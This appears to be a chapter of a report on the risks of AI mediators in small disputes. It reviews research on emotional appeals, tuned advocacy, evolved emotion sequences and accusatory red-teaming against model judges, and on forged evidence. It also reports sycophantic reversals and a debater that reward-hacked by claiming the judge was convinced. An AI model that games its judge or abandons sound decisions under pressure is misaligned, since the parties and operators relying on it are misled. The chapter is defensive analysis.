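A roofer who tells the mediator that they need money by Friday may be giving it useful information, asking for sympathy, or both. So far, emotional appeals look like an unreliable way to sway a model. In the largest test, a defendant's statement left most verdicts unchanged and made the rest harsher about as often as more lenient. But the effect varied a lot between models, so an appeal could still help a party that knows which model is mediating. The obvious defense is to tell the model to ignore emotion, but that could hurt people whose distress is part of their case.

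### Why a caring model might take sides

Developers train models partly by having people or other models rate possible replies, then making replies like the highly rated ones more likely. Raters will usually prefer a reply that comforts someone who sounds frightened to one that cross-examines that person. Developers also train models to avoid contributing to harm. A mediator built on such a model might therefore accept a distressed homeowner's account too readily, skip an awkward question, or propose a lower payment because a higher one seems cruel.

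Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested part of this explanation in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). They rewrote thousands of chatbot replies in a warmer tone, trained five models on them, and compared the warmer models with the originals on questions with known answers, including medical ones. The warmer models gave wrong answers more often, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The gap was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and 6.8 when the user added nothing personal. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

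Retraining alone doesn't explain the errors, because two models trained on the same conversations in a cold style did about as well as the originals or better. Instructing a model to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. An operator who adds "be warm and supportive" to a mediator's prompt may therefore make the mediator somewhat less accurate.

The warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief. But they were answering one person, so the experiment resembles a private intake chat more than an exchange that both parties can see.

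Claims of moral injury may work similarly. People tend to see someone as more moral for having been wronged, which psychologists call the virtuous victim effect. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) examines this effect in LLMs. In a dispute, both parties usually think they are the victim. The homeowner paid a deposit for a roof that leaks, and the roofer did weeks of work without full payment.

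### When hardship matters

Whether a hardship is relevant depends on the question the mediator is trying to answer.

| Hardship | Who caused the leak? | How much should the homeowner pay? | When should things happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The roofer can't make payroll | No bearing | No bearing | May justify quick payment |
| Mold is growing on the homeowner's ceiling | Little bearing | May lower the sum if the roofer caused the leak | May make the repair urgent |
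| The homeowner is caring for a sick aunt | No bearing | No bearing | May affect the date of the repair |

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a case that contains both relevant and irrelevant hardship. A passenger was badly hurt in a car accident, and a court valued the pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law would cap that sum at $250,000, while Nebraska law would not. Details such as caring for a sick aunt made the passenger more sympathetic in some versions of the case and the driver more sympathetic in others. The aunt has no bearing on the damages. The passenger's pain doesn't help decide which state's law applies either, but the $750,000 is meant to compensate for it, so a model that ignored suffering altogether couldn't have arrived at that figure.

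A mediator can properly consider some hardships that a judge would disregard, because the parties may agree to terms that no court would order. If the roofer is short of cash, $4,500 on Friday may suit both sides better than $4,700 next month. The roofer would then be accepting less because of the hardship, so admitting to one isn't always a way to get more.

The jersey dispute that Hale and Gratch used also involves hardship, since the buyer wanted the jersey for a sick nephew. The nephew's illness might be a reason to send the right jersey quickly, but it isn't evidence of whether the listing was misleading.

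### Sympathy experiments on model judges

*Judge AI*, which first appeared in January 2025, compared GPT-4o with 31 US federal judges who had decided the same simulated appeal in earlier research. A lower court had convicted a military commander of aiding war crimes. The commander was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who publicly ridiculed the tribunal. The researchers also varied whether an earlier ruling supported the conviction or undermined it.

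The judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction when the defendant was unsympathetic. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. It followed the earlier ruling more closely than the judges did, and whether the defendant was sympathetic had no significant effect on its decisions. When the defendant was sympathetic but the earlier ruling supported conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, compared with about 40% of the judges.

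GPT-4o's indifference to sympathy isn't clearly a virtue. *Judge AI* acknowledges that a judge could find remorse relevant as a clue to what the defendant intended. Law students in the same experiment also paid little attention to sympathy, and few people would prefer them to experienced judges.

Some newer models did respond to sympathy. In eight tests, models read the full documents rather than a mix of documents and summaries. Llama 4 Scout favored the sympathetic defendant in both of its tests, and GPT-4.1 did so in one of two. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaned against him in one of two, while Gemini 3 Pro showed no effect. *Judge AI* suggests that summarizing may have removed the sympathetic details before GPT-4o could react to them. That seems doubtful, because those details were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

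In the car accident case, GPT-5 chose the legally expected state in all 200 runs, whichever party was more sympathetic. The 61 federal judges who had decided the case earlier did so only 52% of the time, but they weren't swayed by sympathy either. This is good evidence that sympathy doesn't make GPT-5 abandon a clear rule, but weaker evidence about mediation. No rule determines whether the homeowner should pay $4,700 or $4,400, so a model can shift between the two without making an obvious mistake.

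The judges may have been responding to a different moral concern. They applied the Kansas cap in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%. Some of the other models tested, including GPT-4o, also avoided the cap. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges disliked a rule that left a badly injured person undercompensated. If they are right, a party may gain more by arguing that an outcome is unjust than by asking for pity. The homeowner could argue that nobody should pay full price for a roof that leaks, which is a good reason if the roofer is at fault.

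### Emotional statements before simulated jurors

The largest experiment on emotional appeals is Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, which introduces a set of invented US criminal cases called JuryBench. It works as follows:

1. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 deliberately controversial cases, each with background, evidence and a list of possible charges. A practicing lawyer checked them and sent 67 back for rewriting.
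2. Each case had two alternative defendants, one who fitted a common stereotype and one who went against it. GPT-5.4 gave each a statement of about 15 sentences that appealed for sympathy, justified the conduct, expressed remorse, or combined these.
3. Each of 20 models played 12 jurors with different backgrounds and political views.
4. Each juror chose a verdict for each defendant with the statement and without it.

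Wu reports 432,000 decisions, although the design described would produce 480,000. A legal expert rated the severity of every possible verdict from 0 for not guilty to 15 for the gravest crimes, with felonies above 5. The effect of a statement is then:

*severity change = severity without the statement − severity with the statement*

A positive number means that the statement helped the defendant. The table gives the results for six of the models.

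| Model | Average severity change | More lenient | Harsher | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.55 | 15.0% | 5.3% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | +0.33 | 14.1% | 9.1% | 76.8% |
| Grok-4.3 | +0.31 | 18.7% | 12.2% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.11 | 8.8% | 9.0% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.39 | 7.9% | 13.7% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3 | −0.59 | 11.2% | 18.9% | 69.9% |

Between 68% and 86% of verdicts stayed the same, depending on the model. Verdicts became more lenient on average for five models and harsher for 15, although several of these average changes were close to zero. Across all 20 models, statements made about 12% of verdicts more lenient and about 12% harsher.

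Small averages can hide large changes for individual defendants. Gemini 3 Flash changed its verdict in only about a fifth of cases. An average shift of 0.55 points over all cases therefore means the changed verdicts moved by a net average of about 2.7 points, which can be the difference between a felony and a misdemeanor.

Many of the harsher verdicts came from jurors who took regret as an admission of guilt or found the statement inconsistent. People reacted similarly. When 12 Americans without legal training judged 25 of the cases, their verdicts became harsher by an average of 0.29 points, though 70% didn't change. The most common reason they gave for a harsher verdict was that remorse suggested guilt. If a roofer in a mediation writes "I feel terrible about the water in your bedroom", the mediator could likewise treat the apology as a concession about the flashing.

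The comparison doesn't isolate emotion, because the statements also contained legal arguments. One defendant accused of concealing a crime said she feared retaliation against her family, and a Gemini 3 Flash juror changed the verdict to not guilty. Her fear may have earned sympathy, but it was also a possible defense. The human participants who became more lenient likewise did so mainly because they recognized a legal justification, sometimes along with sympathy.

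Wu had the lawyer rate each statement's emotional force and remorse, then compared the ratings with the verdicts. More emotional statements brought more lenient verdicts from a modest majority of models, but harsher ones from some others, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Remorse helped defendants with DeepSeek V4 and Gemini models, among others, but hurt them with Grok-4.3 and a few GPT models. The fit between the defendant's background and the juror's politics predicted verdicts better than either rating. A mediator normally has no assigned politics, so this finding is mainly a reason not to give it a detailed human persona.

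The study has several other limits as a guide to mediation:

- The instructions told jurors to "especially consider the speech" and that their own background might affect their decision, which may have exaggerated both effects.
- The model decided each version separately, so ordinary run-to-run variation may account for some of the changed verdicts.
- Jurors chose among criminal charges and heard only the defendant's statement, while a mediator proposes a sum and usually hears from both sides.
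- GPT-5.4 wrote the statements without trying to find out what would move each model. A party that did so might gain much more.

### Finding the appeal that works

A party could search for an effective appeal the same way it tunes its wording. *EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a search for price negotiations. The software starts with random sequences of seven basic emotions, such as anger followed by sadness. A model playing the buyer then bargains with a model playing the seller, and before each message the software tells the buyer which emotion to adopt. It scores each sequence by how much the buyer saves and how quickly the two agree. It then keeps the best sequences, combines parts of them, makes a few random changes and repeats the process.

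In 20 bargaining scenarios, with GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 as buyers and sellers, this method produced more deals and larger savings than showing no emotion or the same emotion throughout. The target was a seller that could lower its own price, so the result doesn't show how far a neutral mediator would move. But a party could use such a sequence over several rounds of mediation, for example by sounding hurt after one proposal and grateful after the next.

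Appeals to pity may be a poor way to sway an AI mediator. In the main results of *Can You Trick the Grader?*, which cover four models and six sets of math problems, pity raised the average score of incorrect solutions in only 7 of the 24 combinations and lowered it in 17. Appeals to the effort behind the solution raised it in 23, and references to the grader's own past judgments raised it in 22. The paper's example of a pity appeal admits that the solution "may have certain limitations". This concession could explain the poor result, and a similar one may have weakened the appeal for mercy in JuryBench.

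A roofer might therefore do better to describe the care they took than the bills they can't pay. This appeal could also be harder to recognize as manipulation, since the roofer's care is relevant to whether the work was sound.

A party can also follow an emotional appeal with an accusation. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) tests service agents that must follow a company's policy. One simulated customer expresses distress or urgency, and if the agent refuses the request, the customer acts offended and accuses it of being unhelpful and distrustful. The service agent has a written policy to justify its refusal, but a mediator accused of siding with a dishonest roofer could move its proposal by $300 to appear fair without breaking any of its instructions.

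Tuned wording often carries over from one capable model to another, but emotional appeals may not. The statements in JuryBench helped defendants with Gemini 3 Flash and hurt them with Qwen3. Even a party who knew the developer couldn't reliably predict the effect, since the statements slightly hurt defendants on average with Gemini 3.1 Pro. If one of the 20 models had been picked at random, a defendant who made the statement would have received a verdict about 0.11 points harsher on average than one who stayed silent. Keeping the mediator's model secret, or drawing it at random after both sides have filed, may therefore protect better against emotional appeals than against tuned wording.

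Even a party that knows the model can't assume that an appeal will work in its own case, and would have to test it there. Grok-4.3 became more lenient by 0.31 points over all 500 cases, but harsher by the same amount on the 25 that people also judged.

### Telling the model to ignore emotion

Suppose the mediator proposes that the homeowner pay the roofer $4,700. If the homeowner mentions a sick aunt, the figure falls to $4,400, although the aunt should make no difference. If they instead describe their fear about mold in a child's bedroom, which will cost $800 to remove, the figure falls to $3,900, as it should if the roofer caused the leak. The operator then tells the mediator to ignore emotion. Mentioning the aunt no longer costs the roofer $300, but the fearful description of the mold now lowers the figure by only $300, so the homeowner would pay $500 too much.

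The figures are invented, but the risk is real because people often express facts and feelings in the same sentence. "I was too scared to let my daughter sleep in there" conveys distress but also shows that the family lost the use of a room. Rewriting the sentence to remove its tone could remove that fact too.

Instructions about emotion can also fail or have side effects. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, telling a model to ignore persuasion reduced the influence of pity, but appeals to effort still worked. Asking the model to reason step by step tended to make persuasion more effective, because the model repeated the persuasive language in its reasoning. *Judge AI* tested the opposite instruction, telling GPT-4o that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should too. GPT-4o still showed no significant response to sympathy, but the earlier ruling no longer clearly affected its decisions.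 When asked instead to assess the lower court's ruling as a legal scholar, GPT-4o was more likely to endorse the sympathetic defendant's conviction than the unsympathetic defendant's.

Shutting emotion out would also conflict with how many human mediators work. Hale and Gratch cite a survey in which most professional mediators encouraged the parties to express their feelings freely. A party's anger may show the mediator that an apology matters more to them than another $200.

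A better instruction would have the model list each hardship, the issue in the dispute it bears on, and the evidence for it. The mediator should also ask both parties the same question, such as whether the dispute has affected anyone's health, home or ability to work. Otherwise it may learn about the hardship of an expressive party and miss that of one who is embarrassed to complain.

Operators can test whether this works by adding an irrelevant hardship to one copy of a file and a relevant one to another, then writing a calm and a distressed version of each. A good mediator would change its proposed sum only for the relevant hardship, whatever the tone.

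A claimed disability may justify changing the procedure, the amount owed, or both. A homeowner with dyslexia may need to give their account by phone, which shouldn't affect what they owe. But if a leak ruined the only bathroom a homeowner can reach in a wheelchair, the amount should include the cost of staying elsewhere.

A threat of self-harm needs a response even if the mediator suspects it is a tactic. If the roofer writes that they will end their life unless the homeowner pays, the operator's software should pause the bargaining and bring in a trained person. The proposed sum should change only if new facts about the dispute justify it, so that the roofer gets help without gaining money from the threat. A pause could still reward a party that wants delay, such as a homeowner who can't pay yet, so the trained person should also decide when bargaining resumes.

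## Whether rival AI advocates cancel each other out

If the roofer's AI can tune a statement, leave out damaging facts and choose the most effective appeal, an obvious remedy is to give the homeowner an AI that argues back. This works best when the two advocates are about equally good, both know the whole file, and the mediator can check what they write. In experiments, AI judges have responded strongly to who was arguing, so a party with a weaker advocate can easily lose an otherwise even case. A mediator that hears the parties separately may never see one side's reply to the other.

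### When opposing interests bring out the truth

A judge who knows what evidence exists can treat silence as an admission. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines whether competition between the parties can help a judge who knows less. It assumes that the parties can withhold evidence but not fake it. Competition generally isn't enough if the judge is naive or poorly informed. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the judge's need for prior knowledge and skepticism. In a dispute between a roofer and a homeowner, for example, a fact that hurts the roofer helps the homeowner, so one of them will want to reveal it.

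For this to work in a real dispute, five conditions should hold:

- Every important fact helps one of the parties.
- The party it helps knows about it and can prove it.
- Proving it costs less than it would add to the settlement.
- Neither party can fake evidence without the other exposing it.
- The mediator can recognize the better argument when it sees both.

The second condition fails if only the roofer saw the flashing before covering it. The homeowner's AI can argue that the metal was probably too short, but it has no photograph to prove it.

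*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives another reason to use two partisans instead of one neutral investigator. An investigator whose pay depends on the decision has little reason to look for evidence on both sides, because strong evidence for each leaves the case as balanced as finding nothing would. Two advocates who are each paid to win will both keep looking. An AI mediator doesn't work for pay, but the homeowner still has to spend an evening searching an old phone for photographs of the brickwork. An advocate who explains how such a photograph could help the homeowner's case gives them a reason to search.

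Competition between the parties doesn't always reveal more than cooperation would. Gentzkow and Kamenica identified when it is sure to reveal at least as much, whatever the parties' goals. Roughly, each party must be able to reveal alone anything that they could reveal together. The roofer and the homeowner can't, because each has records that the other lacks.

*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) reaches a more hopeful result for parties who have strictly opposed interests and can each commission tests of the facts. When there are only two possibilities, such as the flashing being sound or faulty, the tests always reveal the truth unless neither party has a real stake in what they show. But testing the chimney costs money, and parties to a mediation also share an interest in settling.

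Dishonesty makes matters worse. Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* proposes a model in which evidence is useful because the cost of producing it depends on how the party behaved. An AI advocate can write a true account and a false one at the same cost, so the mediator can infer almost nothing about whether an account is true from how well it is written.

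### A simple model of cancellation

Suppose the result depends on the merits and on how well each side argues:

*log-odds of winning = merits + own advocacy − rival's advocacy*

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so zero means an even case. To turn them back into a probability:

*P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))*

Advocacy cancels out when it is worth the same on both sides, whether that is 2 or 0, and the outcome then depends on the merits. If the roofer's advocacy is worth 0.9 more than the homeowner's, the roofer wins an even case about 71% of the time. The same gap raises a 29% chance of winning to 50%, but a 95% chance only to 98%. A mediator that based its proposal on the roofer's chance of winning the full $9,400 would propose about $6,700 in the even case instead of $4,700.

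Even if rival advocates cancel each other out perfectly, both sides still pay for them. Suppose an advocate worth 0.9 costs $50. Each side gains far more than $50 by hiring one, whatever the other side does, so both hire one. The case is then as even as before, but each side has spent $50 to protect itself from the other.

Advocates that are equal on average may also be unequal in a particular case. If the quality of each side's advocacy varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 0.5, the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 0.7. In an otherwise even case, a gap of that size gives the side with the better advocate a 67% chance of winning.

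The formula assumes that equally good advocates have equal effects whichever side they take. But a simple false story may be easier to argue than a complicated true one. If so, giving both sides the same AI wouldn't make their advocacy equally effective.

### Four advocates before twenty AI judges

Suttle and the computer scientist David Lillis measured the advocate's influence directly in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They chose 15 appeals in which the human judges had disagreed, five each from the US, England and Wales, and Ireland. A dissent suggests that a competent lawyer could have decided the case either way.

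GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates, and each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. Suttle and Lillis then tested 20 AI judges, some of which were the same model with more or less reasoning. Each judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and picked a winner. The sides were random, so an advocate that won well over half the time did so because of its arguments rather than the strength of its cases.

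For each pair of advocates, A and B, they calculated:

*persuadability = |A's wins − B's wins| / (2 × number of trials)*

The measure is 0 if the advocates win equally often, 0.25 if one wins 75% of the time, and 0.5 if one always wins.

Averaged over pairings, the stronger advocate won about 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. In each judge's widest mismatch, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. The lowest averages slightly overstate how persuadable the judges are, because the measure counts chance differences in either direction as persuasion. With about 100 trials per pairing, a judge that ignored the arguments would still seem to favor the "stronger" advocate about 54% of the time.

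The table shows seven of the judges. The last two columns come from follow-up tests, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro.

| AI judge | Stronger advocate won, on average | Stronger advocate won, widest mismatch | Reversed by a one-sided argument | Reversed by swapping the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61% | 67% | 7% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 73% | 11% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
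| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 69% | 90% | 76% | 16% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70% | 82% | 93% | 26% |
| Magistral Small | 61% | 72% | 86% | 38% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 82% | 58% |

In the one-sided test, each judge decided the case from the facts alone, then decided again after reading an argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result, with no reply from the other side. The judges reversed between 7% and 93% of their decisions. The lowest rate, Gemini's, may be mostly noise, since Gemini departed from its usual answer 8% of the time even without any arguments.

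These cases were deliberately hard, and the advocates had instructions to be honest and faithful to the facts. Suttle and Lillis therefore measured the effect of better honest argument in close cases. They didn't test whether an advocate can expose a lie, which matters because most small disputes are about what happened rather than what the law means.

### Why a judge that is hard to persuade may be a bad one

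GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning was, on average, among the judges least influenced by the quality of the advocate. This was probably because it couldn't tell which of two arguments was better, so both advocates won about equally often. Swapping the order of the parties and their arguments reversed 58% of its decisions, about as often as coin flips would. It was also easy to sway when it read only one side.

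Gemini 3 Pro had a similar average, seemingly for a better reason. Its decisions were fairly stable when the order changed, and one-sided arguments rarely changed them, which suggests that they depended more on the case than on the advocacy. An operator who wants a mediator that resists clever advocates should therefore test it with two-sided arguments, one-sided arguments and a change of order.

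Swapping the order of the parties reversed at least 11% of each judge's decisions, and eight of the 20 judges significantly favored either the first or the second party. An operator can run the mediator with the parties in both orders and average the proposals. This doubles the computation but removes most of the effect.

### Whether better arguments or better wording won

If the stronger advocates won by raising legal points the judge would otherwise have missed, it was partly good that the judge was persuaded. Suttle and Lillis tested this by giving some advocates a summary of the arguments the real lawyers had made. When the same model argued both sides, the side with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, winning 51% to 68% of the time. GPT-4o, the weakest advocate, benefited more than GPT-5.1. Legal content clearly mattered, but the effects were mostly small.

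A comparison of US and Irish cases points the same way. Models probably know more US law than Irish law, so they should be better at judging the substance of US arguments. In 34 of 40 comparisons, the quality of the advocate mattered more in the US cases, although the difference was significant in only 13.

Two law graduates then compared 180 pairs of arguments, each pair written for the same side of the same case. They agreed on which argument was more persuasive in only 100 pairs, barely more often than chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the AI judges had, but neither rated GPT-4o lowest, as the AI judges consistently had. The AI judges were apparently reacting to something the graduates didn't value.

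The effect of an advocate's style also depended on which model was judging. Advocates who made more separate points did better when the Qwen models judged and worse when Gemini 3 Pro did. A homeowner's AI that follows general advice about good argument could therefore lose to a roofer's AI that has practiced on the mediator's model.

### Debates before a weaker judge

In AI safety research, early results on debate, from 2024, depended on whether the judge could see the evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts that Khan and colleagues found debate helped when the judge lacked evidence that the debaters had, while Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit when the judge could see everything.

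In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a second agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them; neither was true in the other two. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange with rebuttals.

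That is encouraging for a homeowner with a cheap AI advocate, since one good reply may be enough. But the judge can't check whether the roofer warned the homeowner about the mortar the way it could check a claim about code, by working through an example.

Rebuttals can still be useful when models train through debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), letting the first debater answer its critic partly made up for a weaker judge. When the first debater trained without an opponent, it learned tricks such as writing that the judge was already convinced.

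Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both people and models as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological topics, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. By design, about half of the human judges started with a mistaken belief. The share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41% before reading a debate to 58% afterwards, but the false side still won 42% of the time.

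AI judges without assigned beliefs started out more accurate and had less room to improve. Accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Accuracy for the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. A human who reads both sides' arguments might therefore benefit more from them than the AI mediator does.

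However, people can be manipulated too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater in each pair used a technique that exploits a known bias, such as the tendency to trust a longer answer. Judges sided with that debater in about 62% of cases. Judges who based their decisions on inconsistencies in the debaters' stories sided with that debater in only two of eight cases, which is too few to prove much. Even so, an operator could easily instruct a mediator to look for contradictions first.

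Two AI advocates may help a mediator more by narrowing their disagreement than by arguing. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two models worked through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this procedure than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3% worse. In the roofing dispute, the two AIs could first agree on the date of the storm, the length of the flashing and what the contract covers, and leave the mediator to decide only the points still in dispute.

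When models cooperate, one of them can also mislead the rest. In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) put one persuasive adversary into a group of models discussing a question. The group's accuracy fell by 10–40%, and agreement on wrong answers rose by more than 30%. Adding more models or rounds didn't reliably help. Using the best of several drafts, or material from a document search, could make the adversary's false arguments more convincing. A mediator is in a better position than this group if it knows which model speaks for the roofer and treats that model's arguments as advocacy.

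### Wearing down the other side

An advocate can also win by making the dispute expensive. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulated lawsuits in which two software agents chose from 13 moves, such as requesting documents, asking for sanctions or offering to settle. Rules set the cost of each move and when it was available, and a simulated judge ruled partly at random.

The agents found sequences of moves that were allowed individually but harmful together. In one, an agent alternated moderate document requests with settlement offers. No single request was large enough to be sanctioned, but together they raised the opponent's costs and made settling more attractive, regardless of the merits of the case.

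The simulation shows only that such tactics can emerge, not that they are common or effective. One agent was directly rewarded in training for burdening its opponent, and the simulation did not use real court records. The agents that applied the most pressure also won less often than the others. Badhe writes that stricter sanctions reduced the exploitation, but in the combined results, the average exploitation score was about the same when the judge rarely imposed sanctions (24.6) as when it nearly always did (25.7).

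Mediation has fewer formal moves, but the roofer's AI could still send forty questions, a new counteroffer every morning and a long reply to every summary. The homeowner's AI can draft the answers in seconds, but only the homeowner can look for old receipts, remember conversations with the roofer and decide which offer to accept. The homeowner may settle just to stop the messages. Equal limits on pages, questions and rounds would protect the homeowner better than a faster AI.

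### Unequal access to advocates

Suttle warns in Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"* that persuadable decision-makers favor whoever can afford the best advocates. Cheap AI advocates remove that advantage only if both sides have about equally good ones. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 were both widely available, but the gap between them was enough to decide most of the close cases before some judges. A homeowner who uses an old free model may not realize how much it hurts their chances.

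The damage also depends on the mediator. If one party used GPT-5.1 and the other used GPT-4o, the better-equipped party would gain a much larger advantage with a mediator like DeepSeek 3.1 than with Gemini 3 Pro. Suttle and Lillis want anyone who evaluates an AI tool for legal decisions to measure and disclose how persuadable it is.

An operator could also supply the same AI advocate to both parties, with the same amount of computing time, and include it in the fee. This would help the homeowner most. The roofer could still add a better private advocate, and a repeat user would know from earlier disputes which evidence to collect. The parties would also need good reason to trust that the supplied advocate keeps their secrets from the mediator.

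### Falsehoods that neither side challenges

If both AIs make the same mistake about what the building code requires at a chimney, they will argue about whether the roofer met the wrong standard. Arbel and Hoffman's warning about such shared blind spots has some experimental support. *SLMJury* (2026) tested models on judging whether answers were correct and found that the best judges shared most of their mistakes. The best panel of three was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

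The parties may also both want to hide the same fact. If the roofer did the work without a required permit and the homeowner agreed to this for a lower price, neither side's AI will mention the missing permit. The mediator could then propose that the roofer return to repair the chimney, still without a permit. Having competing advocates doesn't prevent this, because the parties' interests aren't opposed on this fact.

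### Arguments that are too costly to check

A false argument can also survive because finding its flaw takes too much work. Suppose the roofer's AI submits a thirty-step calculation of how moisture moved through the brickwork that contains one bad assumption about the wind. The homeowner's AI rates the result as probably wrong but can't find the mistake with the time and data it has. The mediator then has to weigh a detailed calculation against a vague objection.

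Debate researchers call these obfuscated arguments. They have proposed forms of debate to reduce the problem, but this work is mostly theoretical. Length alone can make a weak argument harder to resist. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues) tested a model that had to make a final decision after reading other models' views. Its accuracy fell when misleading arguments were longer, when more models opposed the right answer, and when those models were more capable.

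The mediator can require whoever makes an argument to make it easy to check. If the roofer's AI can't reduce the moisture calculation to a few claims that the homeowner can check against a photograph, a document or a weather record, the mediator should give the calculation little weight. This will sometimes be unfair to a roofer with a correct but complicated explanation, but in a dispute over $9,400 it may be better than rewarding whoever writes the longest calculation.

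### Private sessions

When a mediator meets each party alone, the exchange is much closer to the one-sided test than to a hearing. Each advocate influences the mediator in turn, and the two effects cancel out only if they happen to concern the same facts and be equally strong.

A mediator may abandon its earlier proposal even when it can see it. In a second version of the one-sided test, Suttle and Lillis showed each judge its original decision before the opposing argument. This made GPT-5.1 less likely to reverse its decision, but made all four Claude set-ups more likely to. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed 55% of its decisions, compared with 11% when it didn't see its earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. A roofer who objects to a proposal in a private chat is in much the same position as the user in that test.

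Letting the mediator ask questions may not be enough protection either. Carro and colleagues also ran sessions in which one expert model argued for an assigned answer, true or false, and the judge could question it. Human judges' accuracy fell slightly, from 51% to 49%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell significantly, from 84% to 77%.

An operator can restore some of the opposition missing from a private session by having a separate model write a single critique of the party's claims before the mediator uses anything from the session. The model would check the claims against the contract, the messages and the other party's statement. Because it would need access to both private files, it should send its critique only to the mediator. It could find that the roofer's dates don't match the text messages, but the files wouldn't show that the conversation on the ladder never happened, so the mediator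 would still have to ask the homeowner about it.

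## Fabricated and AI-generated evidence

A forged photograph or invoice can mislead even a mediator that reads carefully, ignores hidden commands and isn't swayed by tone. Neither people nor software can reliably recognize a good forgery just by examining it. A mediator therefore does best to treat a detector's warning as a reason to ask for something harder to fake, such as the original file or a record sent directly by a bank. US federal judges report few disputes over AI fakes so far, though their reports can't include forgeries that nobody noticed.

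### Sound reasoning from a false document

Suppose the roofer uses AI to write a fake inspection report in five minutes and submits it on the letterhead of a real firm. The report identifies the brickwork as the cause. If the mediator accepts it as genuine and raises its proposal from $4,700 to $8,000, the manipulation effect is $3,300, even though the mediator reasoned sensibly from the file.

Paraphrasing the report or polling several models would therefore not help much. A model that reasons well may even be misled more than one that reasons badly, because it gives a fabricated independent inspection the weight a real one would deserve. But it may also be better at noticing contradictions, such as a report dated before the storm it describes.

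Forgery is also harder to expose through questioning than selective use of true evidence. A roofer who left out a photograph may be surprised by a question about it, but one who forged a report has probably prepared a story to go with it.

### Altered photographs and false bills

In 2025 a London-based academic booked a Manhattan apartment through Airbnb for two and a half months but left after seven weeks because she felt unsafe in the area. The host claimed she had caused $16,000 of damage, and submitted images that included a cracked coffee table, according to Fox Business' *Airbnb apologizes after 'superhost' allegedly used AI-doctored photos to claim $16K*. The guest noticed that the damage to the table looked different from one picture to the next.

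Airbnb nevertheless told her she owed $7,000, according to VICE's *Airbnb Host Accused of Using AI to Fake $16K in Damage*. She appealed without success, pointing out the discrepancies and offering an eyewitness. Five days after The Guardian asked about the case, Airbnb reversed its decision. PetaPixel's *Airbnb Host Allegedly Edited Images to Make False Damages Claim Against Guest* (2025) reports that Airbnb apologized and raised its refund in steps from $670 to the full cost of her stay, about $5,700. The host didn't respond to questions, and the use of AI to make the images remains an allegation.

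The guest could find the discrepancies only because she saw the host's pictures. In a private intake chat, she would have had to rely on the mediator to compare them. A mediator can make such comparisons easier by asking for several pictures of the same damage from angles it chooses. This check should work less well as image software gets better at keeping an object consistent across pictures.

A Chinese crab seller caught a false refund claim in a similar way in November 2025. The buyer had sent videos of dead crabs, but the mix of males and females changed between videos and one crab had an extra leg. Police concluded that the videos were fabricated and detained the buyer for eight days, Wired reported. Insurers see cruder fakes, such as a claim Allianz UK described in 2024 in which someone took a picture of a tradesman's van from social media, added a crack to the bumper and asked for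 the cost of repairs.

Receipts and text messages offer fewer clues than photographs. An invoice has no shadows or reflections to get wrong, and people could fake a screenshot of a conversation long before generative AI. AI makes forgery faster and the forged documents more consistent. The roofer could quickly produce an invoice for flashing, an email from the supplier and a delivery note that all agree, so they would pass a mediator's check for whether the documents match.

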